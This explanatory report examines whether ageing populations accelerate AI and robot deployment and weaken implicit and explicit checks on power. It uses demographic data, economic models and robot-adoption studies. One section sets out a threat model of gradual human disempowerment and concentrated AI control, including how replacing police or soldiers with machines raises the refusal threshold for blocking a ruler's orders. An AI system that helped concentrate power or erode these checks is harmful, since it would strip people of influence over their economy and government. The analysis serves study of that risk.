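# Will ageing populations speed up AI deployment and weaken resistance to human disempowerment?

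## Ageing, disempowerment and the chain of claims between them

Population ageing is a rise in the share of older people in a population. It happens because death rates fall, so more people reach old age, and because fertility falls, so fewer young people come after them, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *An Aging World*. If fertility stays below about two births per couple, the number of parents eventually declines too, and the whole population shrinks. Japan's population began to shrink in 2008. Worldwide, people aged 65 and over made up 10.5% of the population in 2025, and the Bureau expects 19.6% by 2060, according to *By 2060, U.S. Population Will Be Younger Than Almost Half the World's Countries* (2026).

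Employers in several of the countries with the oldest populations already struggle to find staff, just as artificial intelligence (AI) is becoming able to do more of the work. One claim is that this shortage of workers speeds up the replacement of people by AI and robots. There is direct evidence on this, though some of it conflicts. A second claim, which rests mostly on inference, is that the shortage also weakens the political checks that stop a few people, or AI systems themselves, from holding most of the power.

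### Older populations, smaller workforces, older workforces

The word "ageing" often covers three separate changes. A population gets older when retired people make up a larger share of it. A workforce shrinks when fewer people work or look for work. A workforce gets older when people in their fifties and sixties make up a larger share of it, whatever its size.

Italy's workforce is expected to shrink much less than its working-age population. In *Previsioni della popolazione residente, delle famiglie e delle forze lavoro* (2026), Istat, the national statistics office, projects that the population will fall from 58.9 million in 2025 to 55 million in 2050, and the share aged 15 to 64 from 63.4% to 55.3%. That is roughly 7 million fewer people of working age. But the workforce is projected to shrink by only about 3 million, according to the business site Giornale delle PMI (2026), because Istat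 expects a larger share of people to be working or looking for work. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Istat* puts the rise in this participation rate at 4.3 percentage points over 25 years. Among people aged 65 to 74, the rate is expected to rise from 11.8% to 16.5%.

Germany's workforce has aged but so far has not shrunk much. Older people of working age are less likely to have a job than those in mid-career and work shorter hours, so an older working-age population supplies less labour even if its size stays the same. In *The impact of demographic change on labour supply and growth in Germany* (2026), the Bundesbank calculates that this shift in age structure took about 0.4 percentage points a year off economic growth over the past decade and will soon take 0.6. Immigration and higher participation among women and older people made up for the lost workers, and total employment is still close to its record.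 The Bundesbank expects both offsets to weaken.

Even if the workforce shrinks, labour may not become scarce. Labour scarcity here means that employers cannot fill posts at the wages they have been paying, which depends on how much work there is as well as how many people can do it. German industry shed 350,000 jobs in three years, while health and social care took on staff because an older population needs more care.

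### How fast six countries are ageing

The usual measure of ageing is the old-age dependency ratio, the number of people aged 65 and over per 100 people aged 15 to 64. Our World in Data's *Old-age dependency ratio* (2024) cautions that this measure is purely demographic. It counts a 19-year-old student as working-age and a 70-year-old shopkeeper as a dependant. Most international comparisons draw on the United Nations' *World Population Prospects*, whose 2024 edition is still the latest.

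Fleck's *Old Age Dependency* (2026) gives the UN ratios for four of the countries below, and the IMF's *Baby bust* (2024) gives Japan's ratio for 2023. The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* uses the same UN data for all six countries but starts working age at 20, which raises every ratio, so the two halves of the table are not comparable.

| Country | Per 100 aged 15–64, 2026 | Per 100 aged 15–64, 2050 | Per 100 aged 20–64, 1994 | Per 100 aged 20–64, 2024 | Per 100 aged 20–64, 2054 |
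|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | about 50 (2023) | – | 22.6 | 54.9 | 80.0 |
| South Korea | 31.2 | 75.6 | 9.0 | 29.3 | 84.5 |
| China | 21.6 | 52.3 | 10.1 | 23.1 | 64.2 |
| Germany | – | – | 24.1 | 39.8 | 59.7 |
| Italy | 40.7 | 70.4 | 27.0 | 42.0 | 76.6 |
| United States | 29.3 | 37.9 | 21.0 | 30.8 | 42.9 |

Japan is the oldest country today, but South Korea is ageing much faster and overtakes it around 2050. China's ratio nearly triples in thirty years. By contrast, the U.S. Census Bureau expects the United States to fall from 48th oldest country to 110th by 2060, because so many other countries are ageing faster.

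Projections of the working-age population are harder to compare because sources use different age bands and end dates. The OECD projects that between 2024 and 2064 the population aged 20 to 64 will fall by more than 30% in Japan and by more than 35% in Italy and South Korea. The Oman Observer's *How a vast demographic shift will reshape the world* cites UN projections, apparently from before the 2024 edition, that by 2050 there will be 13 million fewer working-age people in South Korea, 10 million fewer in Italy and 200 million fewer in China. The World Economic Forum (2021) reported an older OECD calculation that Japan's population aged 20 to 64 in 2050 would be 60% of its size in 2000. The working-age population may grow in the United States, where The Globalist gives a rise of 8% by 2100, compared with a fall of 27% in Germany.

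Everyone who will be 25 or older in 2050 is already alive, so birth rates from now on can hardly change that year's workforce, but migration can. Istat ranks deaths as the most predictable part of its forecast, followed by births and then migration. Germany's statistics office, Destatis, expects the country to have at least 4 million fewer people of working age by 2070 (*By 2035, one quarter of Germany's population will be aged 67 or over*, 2025). The IW economic institute in Cologne expects a loss of 4.3 million as early as 2036, partly because it thinks tougher migration policy will deter foreign workers (study covered by The News in *German working-age population to shrink dramatically*, 2026). The OECD also notes that the EU's projections for 2050 put the ratio 8 points lower than the UN's for Germany and 10 points lower for Italy.

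The projections diverge widely after 2050. *Aging, Population Projections, and Public Pensions* (İmrohoroğlu, 2025) finds that the ratios in the Census Bureau's zero-immigration and high-immigration scenarios for the United States are about 25 points apart by 2100. For Japan, the UN's high-fertility and low-fertility cases end almost 60 points apart.

### Replacing a worker and helping one

A Reuters report in the South China Morning Post, *Robots to the rescue as South Korea battles severe labour crunch* (2026), describes Lounge X, a company with eight coffee shops in South Korea that have no staff. Customers order at a kiosk and a robot arm makes the drink. This is substitution, in which a machine does a task that a person did or would have done. It would be augmentation if the same arm poured the coffee while a barista dealt with customers and checked each cup, because the barista would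 keep the job and the arm would make it easier. The same equipment can be used in both cases, so counting robots doesn't show which has happened.

Both are forms of deployment, which means AI or robots in actual use in an organisation rather than just invented, announced or on trial. Lounge X's chief executive attributes the unstaffed shops to a steep fall in the number of baristas in their early twenties. Other owners of unstaffed shops mention rising wages as well as difficulty finding staff, and low petty crime makes it safe to leave a shop unattended. It is hard to tell from testimony like this how much of the change ageing caused.

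### Disempowerment and the two kinds of check

Human disempowerment means that people in general lose the ability to influence their economy, government and culture. The term owes much to *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that this could happen slowly, without any AI system seizing power, as machines take over the work that now makes people necessary. Concentrated AI control is narrower and means that a few people or organisations direct the AI systems on which an economy or a state depends. It would disempower nearly everyone else. Disempowerment could also happen with nobody in charge, if firms and governments handed so many decisions to AI systems that no person could follow or reverse them.

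Two kinds of check hinder human disempowerment. Explicit checks are formal restraints on power, such as voting, courts and regulation. Implicit checks arise because rulers and firms need people to work, fight, administer and pay tax. For example, a government that taxes wages has a reason to keep wage earners productive and reasonably content, even if its constitution doesn't require it to. Strikes draw on both kinds of check. Workers call them deliberately, often under a legal right, but a strike has force only if the employer needs the strikers.

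### The argument in four links

The case that ageing leads towards disempowerment has four steps:

1. Ageing makes workers scarce.
2. Scarcity speeds the deployment of AI and robots.
3. Scarcity makes the public accept substitution in more roles.
4. Substitution in those roles weakens the checks on power.

Immigration, later retirement or a slump in demand can stop ageing from causing a labour shortage, which is the first step in the chain, as Germany's recent history suggests. The second step, from shortage to automation, depends on the employer's alternatives to a machine. A firm with plenty of applicants can hire a worker at the going wage instead of buying a robot. If nobody applies, the firm has to close or offer a much higher wage, and even a mediocre robot may then look worth buying.

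In the third step, people accept machines because nobody loses a job to them. If a machine fills a post that has been empty for a year, no union has a member to defend, and a family waiting for a carer may prefer a machine to nothing. The opposition that layoffs would provoke may never form.

The fourth step depends on which roles the machines fill. Unlike robot baristas, machines that replace police officers, soldiers, tax inspectors or civil servants remove a check on a ruler's power, because those workers can refuse to carry out the ruler's orders. The refusal threshold is the share of human staff who must refuse an order before the organisation cannot carry it out. If clearing a public square takes 60 officers from a force of 100, the order fails once 41 refuse. If drones cut the requirement to 20 officers, 81 must refuse, so the order becomes much harder to stop even though the force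 has dismissed no one.

The argument therefore depends on labour shortages reaching the roles that matter for power, which a shortage of café staff does not show. Armies are the most likely place to find shortages in such roles. In *The Senior Bulge*, Cosgrove, Ganesan and colleagues (2025) expect a shrinking pool of recruits to push ageing countries towards smaller, more automated forces, though they add that many operations will still need soldiers on the ground.

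### The case for the opposite conclusion

A shortage of workers normally gives them more leverage. An employer who cannot replace a nurse has to listen to her about pay, hours, and which machines are used on the ward and for what. A state that can barely staff its army or tax offices has more reason to keep the people who work there loyal. On this view, ageing strengthens the implicit check just as AI threatens it. Consistent with this, the Bundesbank reports that many German firms kept staff through years of stagnation because they feared they would not find replacements once the baby boomers retired.

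Older voters may also slow AI deployment. In Italy, on Istat's figures, the share of residents over 14 who are 65 or older will grow from 28% to 38% by 2050. Cosgrove and colleagues describe older adults as among the least likely to change their attitudes to new technology, and consider cultural acceptance a bigger barrier than cost to robots in elder care. An older electorate might insist on human doctors, judges and benefits staff.

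Neither point is decisive. Retired people have no job for AI to take, and they depend heavily on the services that run short of staff, so their interests could outweigh their caution. The bargaining argument holds only while employers lack a good substitute for workers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage once AI provides one. Labour shortages could therefore increase workers' power in jobs that machines still do badly, and speed its loss in jobs that machines have just become able to do. The two views differ less on economics than on which group of jobs will be larger, and when.

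### Separating cause from correlation

Japan, Germany and South Korea are ageing and use many robots. They also build a lot of cars and electronics, and those industries buy robots whether or not the population is ageing. A simple correlation between ageing and robot use therefore combines the effects of ageing and industry. Automation might also cause ageing, if it drives young workers to emigrate.

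Economists try to get around this with an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome in no other way. For ageing, the standard choice is birth rates several decades ago. A country where births collapsed in the 1970s has few workers in their forties and fifties today, and no factory manager who orders robots now had any influence on that. The method keeps only the part of today's ageing that old birth rates predict, and asks whether robot use rises with that part. With a single instrument the estimate is a ratio:

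$$\hat{\beta} = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{past births},\ \text{robots today})}{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{past births},\ \text{ageing today})}$$

In an invented example, each extra child per woman in the 1970s goes with 10 fewer older people per 100 of working age today, and with 2 fewer robots per thousand workers. Dividing 2 by 10 gives an effect of 0.2 more robots per thousand workers for each additional older person per 100 of working age.

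The estimate depends on the assumption that past births affect robot adoption only through age structure. But families may have had fewer children where women had more schooling or industry was more advanced, and either could increase robot adoption regardless of age structure. Researchers can adjust for the influences they can measure, but they cannot prove that no others remain. The method also estimates only the overall effect of ageing, so a positive result would not show that a scarcity of workers was the reason. An older population also buys different things, which could affect robot adoption too.

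Different kinds of evidence therefore bear on different links. Population and vacancy figures test whether ageing makes workers scarce. Evidence on whether scarcity speeds deployment comes from economic theory, statistics across countries, surveys of firms, observed deployments, and natural experiments in which workers left suddenly for reasons unrelated to technology. Opinion polls and votes are the main evidence on public acceptance, although few people have yet had to choose between a machine and an empty post. The evidence for the last link comes from political theory, the history of labour shortages, and the early use of AI by armies, police forces and public offices. This evidence is all indirect because, as Kulveit and colleagues point out, nobody has ever observed a society that could run without its people.

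## Economic theory: when a shortage of workers makes machines pay

A firm replaces a worker with a machine when the machine does the same work for less money. Ageing can make the machine the cheaper option by making workers more expensive. Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Demographics and Automation* (2021) gives the fullest account of how this happens, combining a model of how firms choose between people and machines with data on factory robots. The model also helps to show which kinds of AI a labour shortage should speed up and which it should hardly affect.

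### Which tasks go to machines

In the model, every industry needs both production and service tasks. Production tasks, such as welding or packing, take strength and dexterity, and middle-aged workers do all of them. Older workers do all the service tasks, such as supervision or bookkeeping. The middle-aged group includes younger workers, and in the data the line between the two groups is age 56. In reality, work is divided much less sharply by age, but people do tend to leave heavy manual work as they get older.

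Machines can do some production tasks but not others. In a task that a machine can do,

$$\text{output} = A\,l + m$$

Here l is the amount of labour, m is the amount of machine time, and A is how much a unit of labour produces compared with a unit of machine time. Because the two terms simply add up, people and machines are perfect substitutes within the task, and the firm uses whichever is cheaper. A unit of output costs W/A if a worker on wage W makes it, and R if the firm rents a machine at that price. So the firm automates when

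$$R < \frac{W}{A}$$

Say a packer earns €40 an hour and packs twice as much as a machine, so A is 2. Packing a machine's hourly output by hand then costs €20, so the firm won't rent a machine for €22 an hour. If the packer's wage rises to €46, the same output costs €23 by hand and the firm switches to the machine, even though the machine hasn't improved.

Ageing raises W because it moves people out of the group that does production tasks, and firms bid against each other for those who remain. The wage of older workers falls because there are more of them. Acemoglu and Restrepo prove that as the older share of the workforce rises, industries that already automate continue to do so and others may start. In an earlier version, *Demographics and Automation* (2018), they also prove that no industry automates as long as middle-aged workers are plentiful enough, because their wage stays too low.

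Higher wages also affect which machines get developed. If an industry has to combine its tasks in fixed proportions, the saving from automating one of them is

$$\pi = 1 - \frac{AR}{W}$$

When labour costs €46 an hour, the packing machine saves about 4%, and at €55 it would save 20%. Bigger savings let the industry cut its prices, sell more and buy more of the technology. This gives the technology's developer a reason to automate tasks that no machine can do yet, until automating one more would cost more than it brings in. The response is strongest in industries that rely heavily on middle-aged workers, and in those whose tasks are technically easy to automate.

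The model applies only imperfectly to AI that does office work. It assumes that older workers do service tasks such as bookkeeping, so ageing makes bookkeepers more plentiful and cheaper. Taken literally, this implies that ageing weakens the case for automating bookkeeping. But everyone in the model has a job, whereas real people retire, which takes staff from both offices and factories. The model also leaves out the extra care that an older population needs. Its more general result, that ageing encourages firms to automate the particular work for which it makes people scarce, still applies.

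### Why productivity may rise or fall

When a welder becomes a supervisor, the economy loses one person's production work and gains one person's service work. Acemoglu and Restrepo write the effect on output per worker, y, of a rise in the older share of the workforce, φ, as

$$\frac{1}{2-\eta}\,\frac{\partial y}{\partial \varphi} = V - W + R\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial \varphi}$$

The fraction at the front is a positive constant, V is the wage of older workers and m is now the number of machines per worker. Earnings usually peak in people's forties, so V tends to be lower than W, and the difference is a loss. The last term is the value of the extra machines that firms bring in. If a worker's output falls from €50,000 to €44,000 a year when they change role, those machines must contribute more than €6,000 a year for total output to rise.

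This formula holds the available technology fixed. Machines invented in response to the shortage add a further gain, but the theory does not guarantee that this gain is large enough. It more firmly predicts that industries that are easy to automate will gain productivity relative to the rest, and that workers' share of income in those industries will fall more.

Automation can also spread without making a country much richer. The packing machine that saves 4% takes over the packer's whole task but barely lowers the price of packing, so it creates little new demand for workers elsewhere. A machine that saved 60% would lower prices enough to raise demand for the tasks that people still do. In the model, machines that save little lower the wages of middle-aged workers, but always by less than ageing raised them. Workers in countries that import the machines lack this protection, so their wages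 can fall because Japan or Germany is ageing, even if their own country has plenty of workers.

### How much sooner firms adopt

To see how much time a labour shortage saves, suppose that the cost of a machine falls steadily, at a continuous rate of g per year:

$$R(t) = R_0\,e^{-gt}$$

The firm adopts the machine on the day when its cost reaches W/A, which happens at

$$t^{*} = \frac{1}{g}\,\ln\frac{A R_0}{W}$$

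If ageing raises the wage by a fraction x, the W in this formula becomes W(1 + x), and adoption comes forward by

$$\Delta t = \frac{\ln(1+x)}{g}$$

How much sooner the firm adopts depends only on the size of the wage rise and how fast machine costs fall, not on the machine's starting cost or the worker's productivity. The following figures illustrate the formula and are not estimates of how ageing affects wages. A 10% higher wage leads a firm to adopt about 1.9 years sooner if machine costs fall 5% a year, but about two weeks sooner if they fall 13-fold a year (g = ln 13, or about 2.6).

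| How fast the machine's cost falls | Wage 10% higher | Wage 30% higher | Wage doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% a year | 1.9 years | 5.2 years | 13.9 years |
| 20% a year | 6 months | 1.3 years | 3.5 years |
| 4.7-fold a year | 3 weeks | 2 months | 5 months |
| 13-fold a year | 2 weeks | 5 weeks | 3 months |

The two fastest rates come from Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI. They tracked the lowest cost at which any AI model could reach a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell 13-fold a year on average. It fell faster just after a model first reached a score, and the decline slowed to 4.7-fold a year two years later. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the cost of scoring 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions fell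 from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents.

Other estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one study in which the cost of solving a problem fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.23-fold on another. Even at the slower rate, a 10% wage rise brings adoption forward by only a month. For pure software, then, a labour shortage should make little difference to when AI becomes worth using.

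Ageing should matter much more for robots and for care. A machine that lifts a patient needs motors, sensors and safety engineering, and we have no reason to expect these to become many times cheaper every year. If their cost falls by a few percent a year, a shortage of carers could make the machine worth using years earlier. But the formula applies only while cost is the obstacle. If no machine can do the job safely at any price, higher wages for carers can help only indirectly, by encouraging someone to develop one.

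### The costs that fall slowly

The price of an AI model is only part of what a firm pays to use it. The firm also has to connect the model to its own systems, check the output, train staff, and insure against mistakes or accept liability for them. Much of that cost is skilled people's time, which does not get 13 times cheaper each year. Roodman and Bye themselves describe benchmarks as an imperfect proxy for what AI costs in the market. A low price for a given benchmark score also does not mean that the model can replace an employee. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of staff (*Our latest work*).

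These slower-falling costs can restore the effect of ageing. Suppose the AI model accounts for 10% of the cost of automating an office job and its cost falls 13-fold a year, while the other 90% falls 5% a year. After two years, the model makes up less than a thousandth of the total cost, which is then falling by about 5% a year. If the firm would otherwise have automated the job in year four, a 10% higher wage brings the date forward by about 1.9 years, as in the robot example.

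How much ageing speeds up adoption therefore depends on how quickly a technology's costs fall, not on whether it is a robot or software. For a translation tool that staff can use through a web page, nearly all of the cost is the model, which is quickly getting cheaper, so ageing should hardly affect when firms adopt it. An AI system that handles insurance claims also has to work with old databases and satisfy a regulator. Those costs fall slowly, so a shortage of claims handlers could bring adoption forward by a year or more. As models get cheaper, more uses of AI will resemble the claims system, because the price of the model will no longer be what holds them back.

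### How ageing can slow new technology

An older and smaller population also weakens some of the forces that produce and spread new machines. Developing a product costs much the same whether it sells a hundred copies or a million, so fewer projects are worth starting when the market shrinks. This matters most for products tailored to one country, such as software for its tax law or care regulations, and less for factory robots and general-purpose AI models, which companies can sell worldwide. Some markets, however, grow as the population ages. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite studies showing that drug companies responded to demographic change by developing more drugs for growing groups of patients, and makers of care equipment have the same incentive.

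Fewer young people also means fewer researchers. In the model in Basso and Jimeno (2020), *From Secular Stagnation to Robocalypse?*, a fixed share of each new generation of workers goes into research, so a fall in births eventually shrinks the number of people who invent products and automate existing ones. AI that does research could make up for some of this loss.

Slower population growth may also mean fewer new firms. A start-up can plan its work around machines from the first day, whereas an established company has to reorganise its staff and premises. If fewer people start companies, AI may spread more slowly even where it would be profitable. It is hard to tell from theory how large this effect is. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (Yango, 2026), for instance, assumes that the number of firms rises and falls with the population, and sets up its model so that having fewer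 firms does not directly reduce productivity.

People close to retirement have less reason to learn new tools. If a course costs €6,000 in fees and lost time and makes a worker €1,500 a year more productive, it pays for itself in four years, so it is worthwhile for a 40-year-old but not for a 63-year-old who will retire at 66. This mainly holds back augmentation, which requires the worker to master the tool. It holds back substitution less, because the worker being replaced doesn't need to learn anything. An employer with many staff in their sixties may therefore skip the training, wait for them to retire and automate their posts.

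Very fast automation could itself push older people out of the workforce. *Too fast to adjust* (Levy Yeyati, 2026) models displaced workers queuing for a limited number of training places. The technology eventually takes over the same amount of work at any speed, but if it goes from 10% to 90% of its final use in 4.4 years instead of 14.6, the share of displaced workers who leave the labour force for good rises from 8% to 26%. For older workers, leaving usually means retirement. A country could end up with fewer people available for the jobs that machines still can't do.

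### Cheaper capital from retirement saving

People who expect to live longer need to save more for retirement. More saving lowers interest rates, which makes machines cheaper to finance. The yearly cost of a machine is roughly

$$R = p\,(r + \delta)$$

where p is the purchase price, r the interest rate and δ the share of its value that the machine loses each year. A robot that costs €100,000 and loses 8% a year costs €12,000 a year at an interest rate of 4%, and €10,000 at 2%. For a firm choosing between the robot and a worker, that cut has the same effect as a 20% pay rise for the worker. The effect is weaker for a business that pays for AI by the month, although its supplier still has to finance data centres.

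Ageing can therefore encourage automation even where firms have no trouble hiring. In Yango's model, a small rise in the chance of surviving into retirement makes workers save more. The economy accumulates both ordinary capital and AI capital, and the real interest rate falls by about 0.2%. A small improvement in AI raises the rate by about 0.08%, because firms compete for money to invest in it. If investment in AI is large enough, it could use up the cheap capital that retirement saving provides. The model leaves out international lending, but Japanese savers can finance data centres in Texas, so the cheaper capital needn't benefit firms in the ageing country.

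### Models of the whole economy

General-equilibrium models let wages, interest rates and prices adjust together, so they can include several of these forces at once. Basso and Jimeno divide research into innovation, which creates new goods, and automation, which finds ways for robots to make existing goods. Both compete for the same researchers and funds. New goods need human workers at first, and robots can take over production only later. Automation depends on innovation because without new goods there is eventually nothing left to automate.

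In this model, a fall in fertility makes labour scarcer, so wages rise and automation becomes more profitable. Goods that people make become less profitable, so investors have less reason to create new ones. The economy ends up with more automation, a smaller share of income for workers and slower growth in income per person. Basso and Jimeno also ran the model with population projections for the United States and for Germany, France, Italy and Spain combined. Ageing increased automation in both cases, and more so in the four European countries. According to their VoxEU summary, *Demographics and technology explain secular stagnation and more*, ageing first raised growth and later lowered it.

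Several of these results depend on a restriction on robots. Basso and Jimeno assume that robots become harder to make as the economy grows more complex, so that doubling the investment in making robots yields less than twice as many. If s is the percentage rise in robot production for each 1% rise in investment, with s below 1, long-run growth is

$$g_{\text{output}} = (g_{\text{population}})^{1/s}$$

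Each g is a growth factor, so 1.01 means growth of 1% a year. If s were 0.5, a population growing 1% a year would give output growth of about 2%, or 1% per person. Halving population growth would also halve output growth per person. The proof assumes a growing population, so the result does not strictly apply to a country like Japan.

The restriction also makes the price of robots rise in line with wages in the long run, unlike the recent price of AI. Without any restriction, the price of robots would fall to zero and robots would make everything. Basso and Jimeno also try a version in which robots get easier to make for some decades before the restriction applies. Automation then increases sharply and labour's share of income falls much further. Automation eventually hurts growth too, because it draws money away from creating new goods. They call this outcome a "robocalypse", and it resembles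 AI more closely than their main case does, at least on prices.

In the model, later retirement matters more than most of the other changes tested. If the retirement age rises with life expectancy, so that people spend the same proportion of their adult lives working, ageing no longer increases automation. The same is true if workers' skills improve enough to make up for their smaller numbers. Even in theory, then, ageing does not have to increase automation, and governments can weaken the link with pension rules.

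Yango models the effect of AI on wages, without treating inventors separately. Firms produce with ordinary capital, labour and AI capital, and the effect depends on how easily AI can replace labour. This is measured by the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage change in the ratio of AI to labour that firms use when their relative price changes by 1%. If the elasticity is between 1 and about 3, more AI raises wages but reduces the share of income that goes to workers. Above about 3, it reduces both. At Yango's chosen value of 2, 10% more AI capital raises output by 1.4% and wages by 0.35%, and lowers the labour share by 1%.

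Yango calls an elasticity above 3 implausible because published estimates run from about 0.4 to 1.3. But those estimates are for capital in general, such as buildings and ordinary machinery, and Yango concedes that direct estimates for AI are scarce. An AI system that can do most of an accountant's work is a much closer substitute for the accountant than an office building is. The elasticity may well rise as AI improves, so past estimates are weak evidence about whether wages will hold up.

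The model is also a poor match for a country with a shrinking workforce. In the model, ageing means that people live longer, and they respond by working more hours and having fewer children. AI spreads because saving rises, not because employers can't find staff. In the baseline, each working household is followed by two in the next generation, so the workforce doubles every generation. Neither this model nor Basso and Jimeno's describes the case that matters most for this report, an economy in which the workforce shrinks while AI rapidly gets cheaper.

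### How a substitute caps wages

Scarcity raises wages only as long as employers have no close substitute for the worker. If a machine can do a whole job, no employer needs to pay more than the machine costs for the same output. In the notation of the task model, that ceiling is

$$W \le A\,R$$

Suppose a shortage of bookkeepers would push their wage from €25 an hour to €35, but an AI system can do the same work for €28, including the cost of checking it. Employers will then pay bookkeepers no more than €28, however few remain. If the system's cost falls to €20, they will pay no more than €20. Bookkeepers who can earn €24 elsewhere will leave, and employers will replace them with the AI system without dismissing anyone.

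The ceiling applies only where the machine can do every part of the job. If AI takes over the records that fill a third of a nurse's day, the hospital still needs someone to treat patients. Each nurse can then look after more patients, which eases the shortage, but nurses' pay can keep rising because nothing replaces them at the bedside. The bargaining power that workers gain from scarcity therefore depends on the tasks machines cannot do.

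In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) takes this to its limit by considering AI that can do all economically valuable work. In this model, wages converge to the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce what a person does, and labour's share of total income tends to zero. Output becomes the sum of what computers and people contribute, as it already is within a single automated task in Restrepo's model with Acemoglu. Losing a worker then doesn't change the value of the other workers' labour, so a country could lose half its workforce to retirement without wages rising.

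## Statistics across countries and cities: ageing and industrial robots

Economic models predict that ageing encourages automation, but they don't show how large the effect is. Factories are the best place to measure it, because there are counts of industrial robots for dozens of countries over two decades. Acemoglu and Restrepo used these counts to test their own model. They found that countries that aged faster added more robots, and that ageing alone accounts for about 35% of the variation between countries in robot adoption.

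### How the study measured ageing and robots

The robot counts come from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body that surveys robot suppliers worldwide. For each of 60 countries, Acemoglu and Restrepo divided the change in the number of robots between 1993 and 2014 by the number of industrial workers in 1990. Because the denominator is fixed at its 1990 level, later factory layoffs don't raise a country's figure. The sample excludes Japan, although it has the oldest population and uses many robots. Until 2000 the IFR counted some single-purpose machines in Japan as robots, so the Japanese figures aren't comparable over time.

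The study measures ageing by the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55. Unlike the old-age dependency ratio, this measure counts people in their late fifties as older. Part of the change is a forecast. A robot lasts about 12 years, so a firm that bought one in 2013 had reason to think about who would be available to work in 2025. Over the period, the ratio rises by 51 percentage points in Germany and 28 in the United States.

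The main calculation is a regression:

$$\text{robots added per year} = \beta \times \text{ageing} + \text{controls} + \text{error}$$

Robots are counted per thousand industrial workers. The controls adjust for region and for each country's initial income, population, schooling and age structure. The estimate of β is 0.73, with a standard error of 0.22, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Germany's ageing exceeds America's by roughly 0.2 (20 percentage points). Multiplying that by 0.73 gives about 0.15 extra robots per thousand workers each year, or 3 over the whole period, which is half of the actual difference between the two countries in robots added.

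The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In the published version, a 10-point rise in ageing is associated with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, at a time when the average country added about 3. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 2018 draft gave only 0.9, although it put the share of variation that ageing explains slightly higher, at close to 40%. The draft attributed 25% of the gap between Germany and the United States to ageing, while the published version attributes 50%. The latter figure rises to about 80% if countries with more manufacturing are given more weight, and MIT News' *Study* reports the 80% figure.

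The 35% comes from ageing alone, with no controls. It therefore includes the effect of anything that tends to accompany ageing, such as wealth.

### Testing whether ageing is the cause

Automation might itself change who moves in or out of a country, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used birth rates from 1950 to 1984 as an instrumental variable for ageing. The estimate rose only from 0.73 to 0.78, so migration does not seem to explain the result. Among the 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, these birth rates predict ageing less reliably. A simpler instrument, the fall in birth rates between 1960 and 1980, predicts ageing better there and gives a somewhat larger effect.

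Countries where births fell early might also differ in some lasting way, such as having better engineering schools. To test this, Acemoglu and Restrepo split the data at 2005 and found that the same country added robots faster in the period when it aged faster, so a permanent national trait cannot be the whole explanation. However, this estimate is only borderline significant (0.92, with a standard error of 0.48), and other changes that happened at the same time as ageing could still explain the result.

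The timing also fits the idea that firms buy robots because they are short of workers or expect to be. Ageing between 1950 and 1990 does not predict how many robots a country added after 1993, but ageing up to 2015 does, and the ageing then forecast for the following decade has about the same effect.

### Imports, exports and patents

Trade data provide a check on the result that doesn't rely on the IFR's counts. Across 129 countries, a 20-point rise in ageing is associated with about 64% more robot imports relative to imports of other industrial equipment and materials. Ageing is also associated with higher imports of automatic welding machines, computer-controlled machine tools and knitting machines. However, the evidence is weaker for robot imports than for robot counts. With the usual controls, a test designed for weak instruments does not rule out zero effect in the full sample.

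Ageing countries also seem to develop more of this technology. The same 20-point rise roughly doubles robot exports relative to other industrial exports, in a sample of 103 countries that includes Japan. It also goes with 24% more robot patents relative to other patents. The export result holds up well, but the patent result is much less certain when Acemoglu and Restrepo use the birth-rate instrument and adjust for the size of each country's manufacturing sector.

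The export result also matters for younger countries, because they can buy machines that older countries developed. Germany and Japan made more than 80% of the robots installed worldwide in 2017. If AI spreads the same way, a shortage of workers in one country could speed up automation in countries without one.

### American cities

There are no counts of robots for individual American cities, so Acemoglu and Restrepo used the location of robot integrators, the firms that install, program and maintain robots. They compared 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that each form a local labour market. About 20% of zones had an integrator. A 10-point rise in ageing between 1990 and 2015 raised the chance of having one by 6.45 percentage points.

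This result depends heavily on the birth-rate instrument. Without it, the same rise in ageing goes with an increase of only about 1.5 points. The instrument could well be correcting a real problem. Americans often move between cities, and if young workers move to towns with busy, automated factories, those towns become younger, which hides the effect of ageing. But if towns with low birth rates in the 1960s differed in other ways that affected their factories, the larger figure is too high.

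### Evidence that a shortage of workers is the reason

Firms in ageing populations may buy robots because middle-aged manual workers are scarce. If so, ageing should raise those workers' wages, and robots should compete mainly with them. Both seem to be true. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that ageing raises manufacturing wages relative to wages elsewhere, and that in American cities the rise is larger for blue-collar workers. Where American industries adopted robots, employment and pay fell mostly among people aged 35 to 54, with mild effects on people over 55.

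Data on 19 industries in 58 countries also support the model's predictions that ageing increases robot adoption more in industries that employ many middle-aged workers and in industries that are easy to automate. A 10-point rise in ageing adds 0.25 robots per thousand workers each year in chemicals, plastics and pharmaceuticals, which rely heavily on middle-aged workers, but only 0.05 in textiles. The pattern also appears across industries within the same country, so a country's general preference for robots cannot explain it.

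The prediction about middle-aged workers has weaker support. In the 24 countries with more detailed employment data, the link with middle-aged workers is no longer statistically significant once the study uses the birth-rate instrument and adjusts for how many robots each industry already had. The link with ease of automation remains. The theory also implies that a larger share of women in the workforce should encourage automation, because women are less likely than men to do blue-collar work, but the study finds no consistent sign of this.

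Ageing has no clear effect on overall productivity. A 10-point rise in ageing is associated with a 1.9% fall in output per worker, but the standard error is twice that size. The same rise is associated with a productivity gain of about 16% between 1995 and 2007 in industries that are easy to automate, relative to other industries. Workers' share of income also falls in ageing countries, generally by more in these industries. So workers can end up with a smaller share of their industry's income even when it adopts robots because of a labour shortage.

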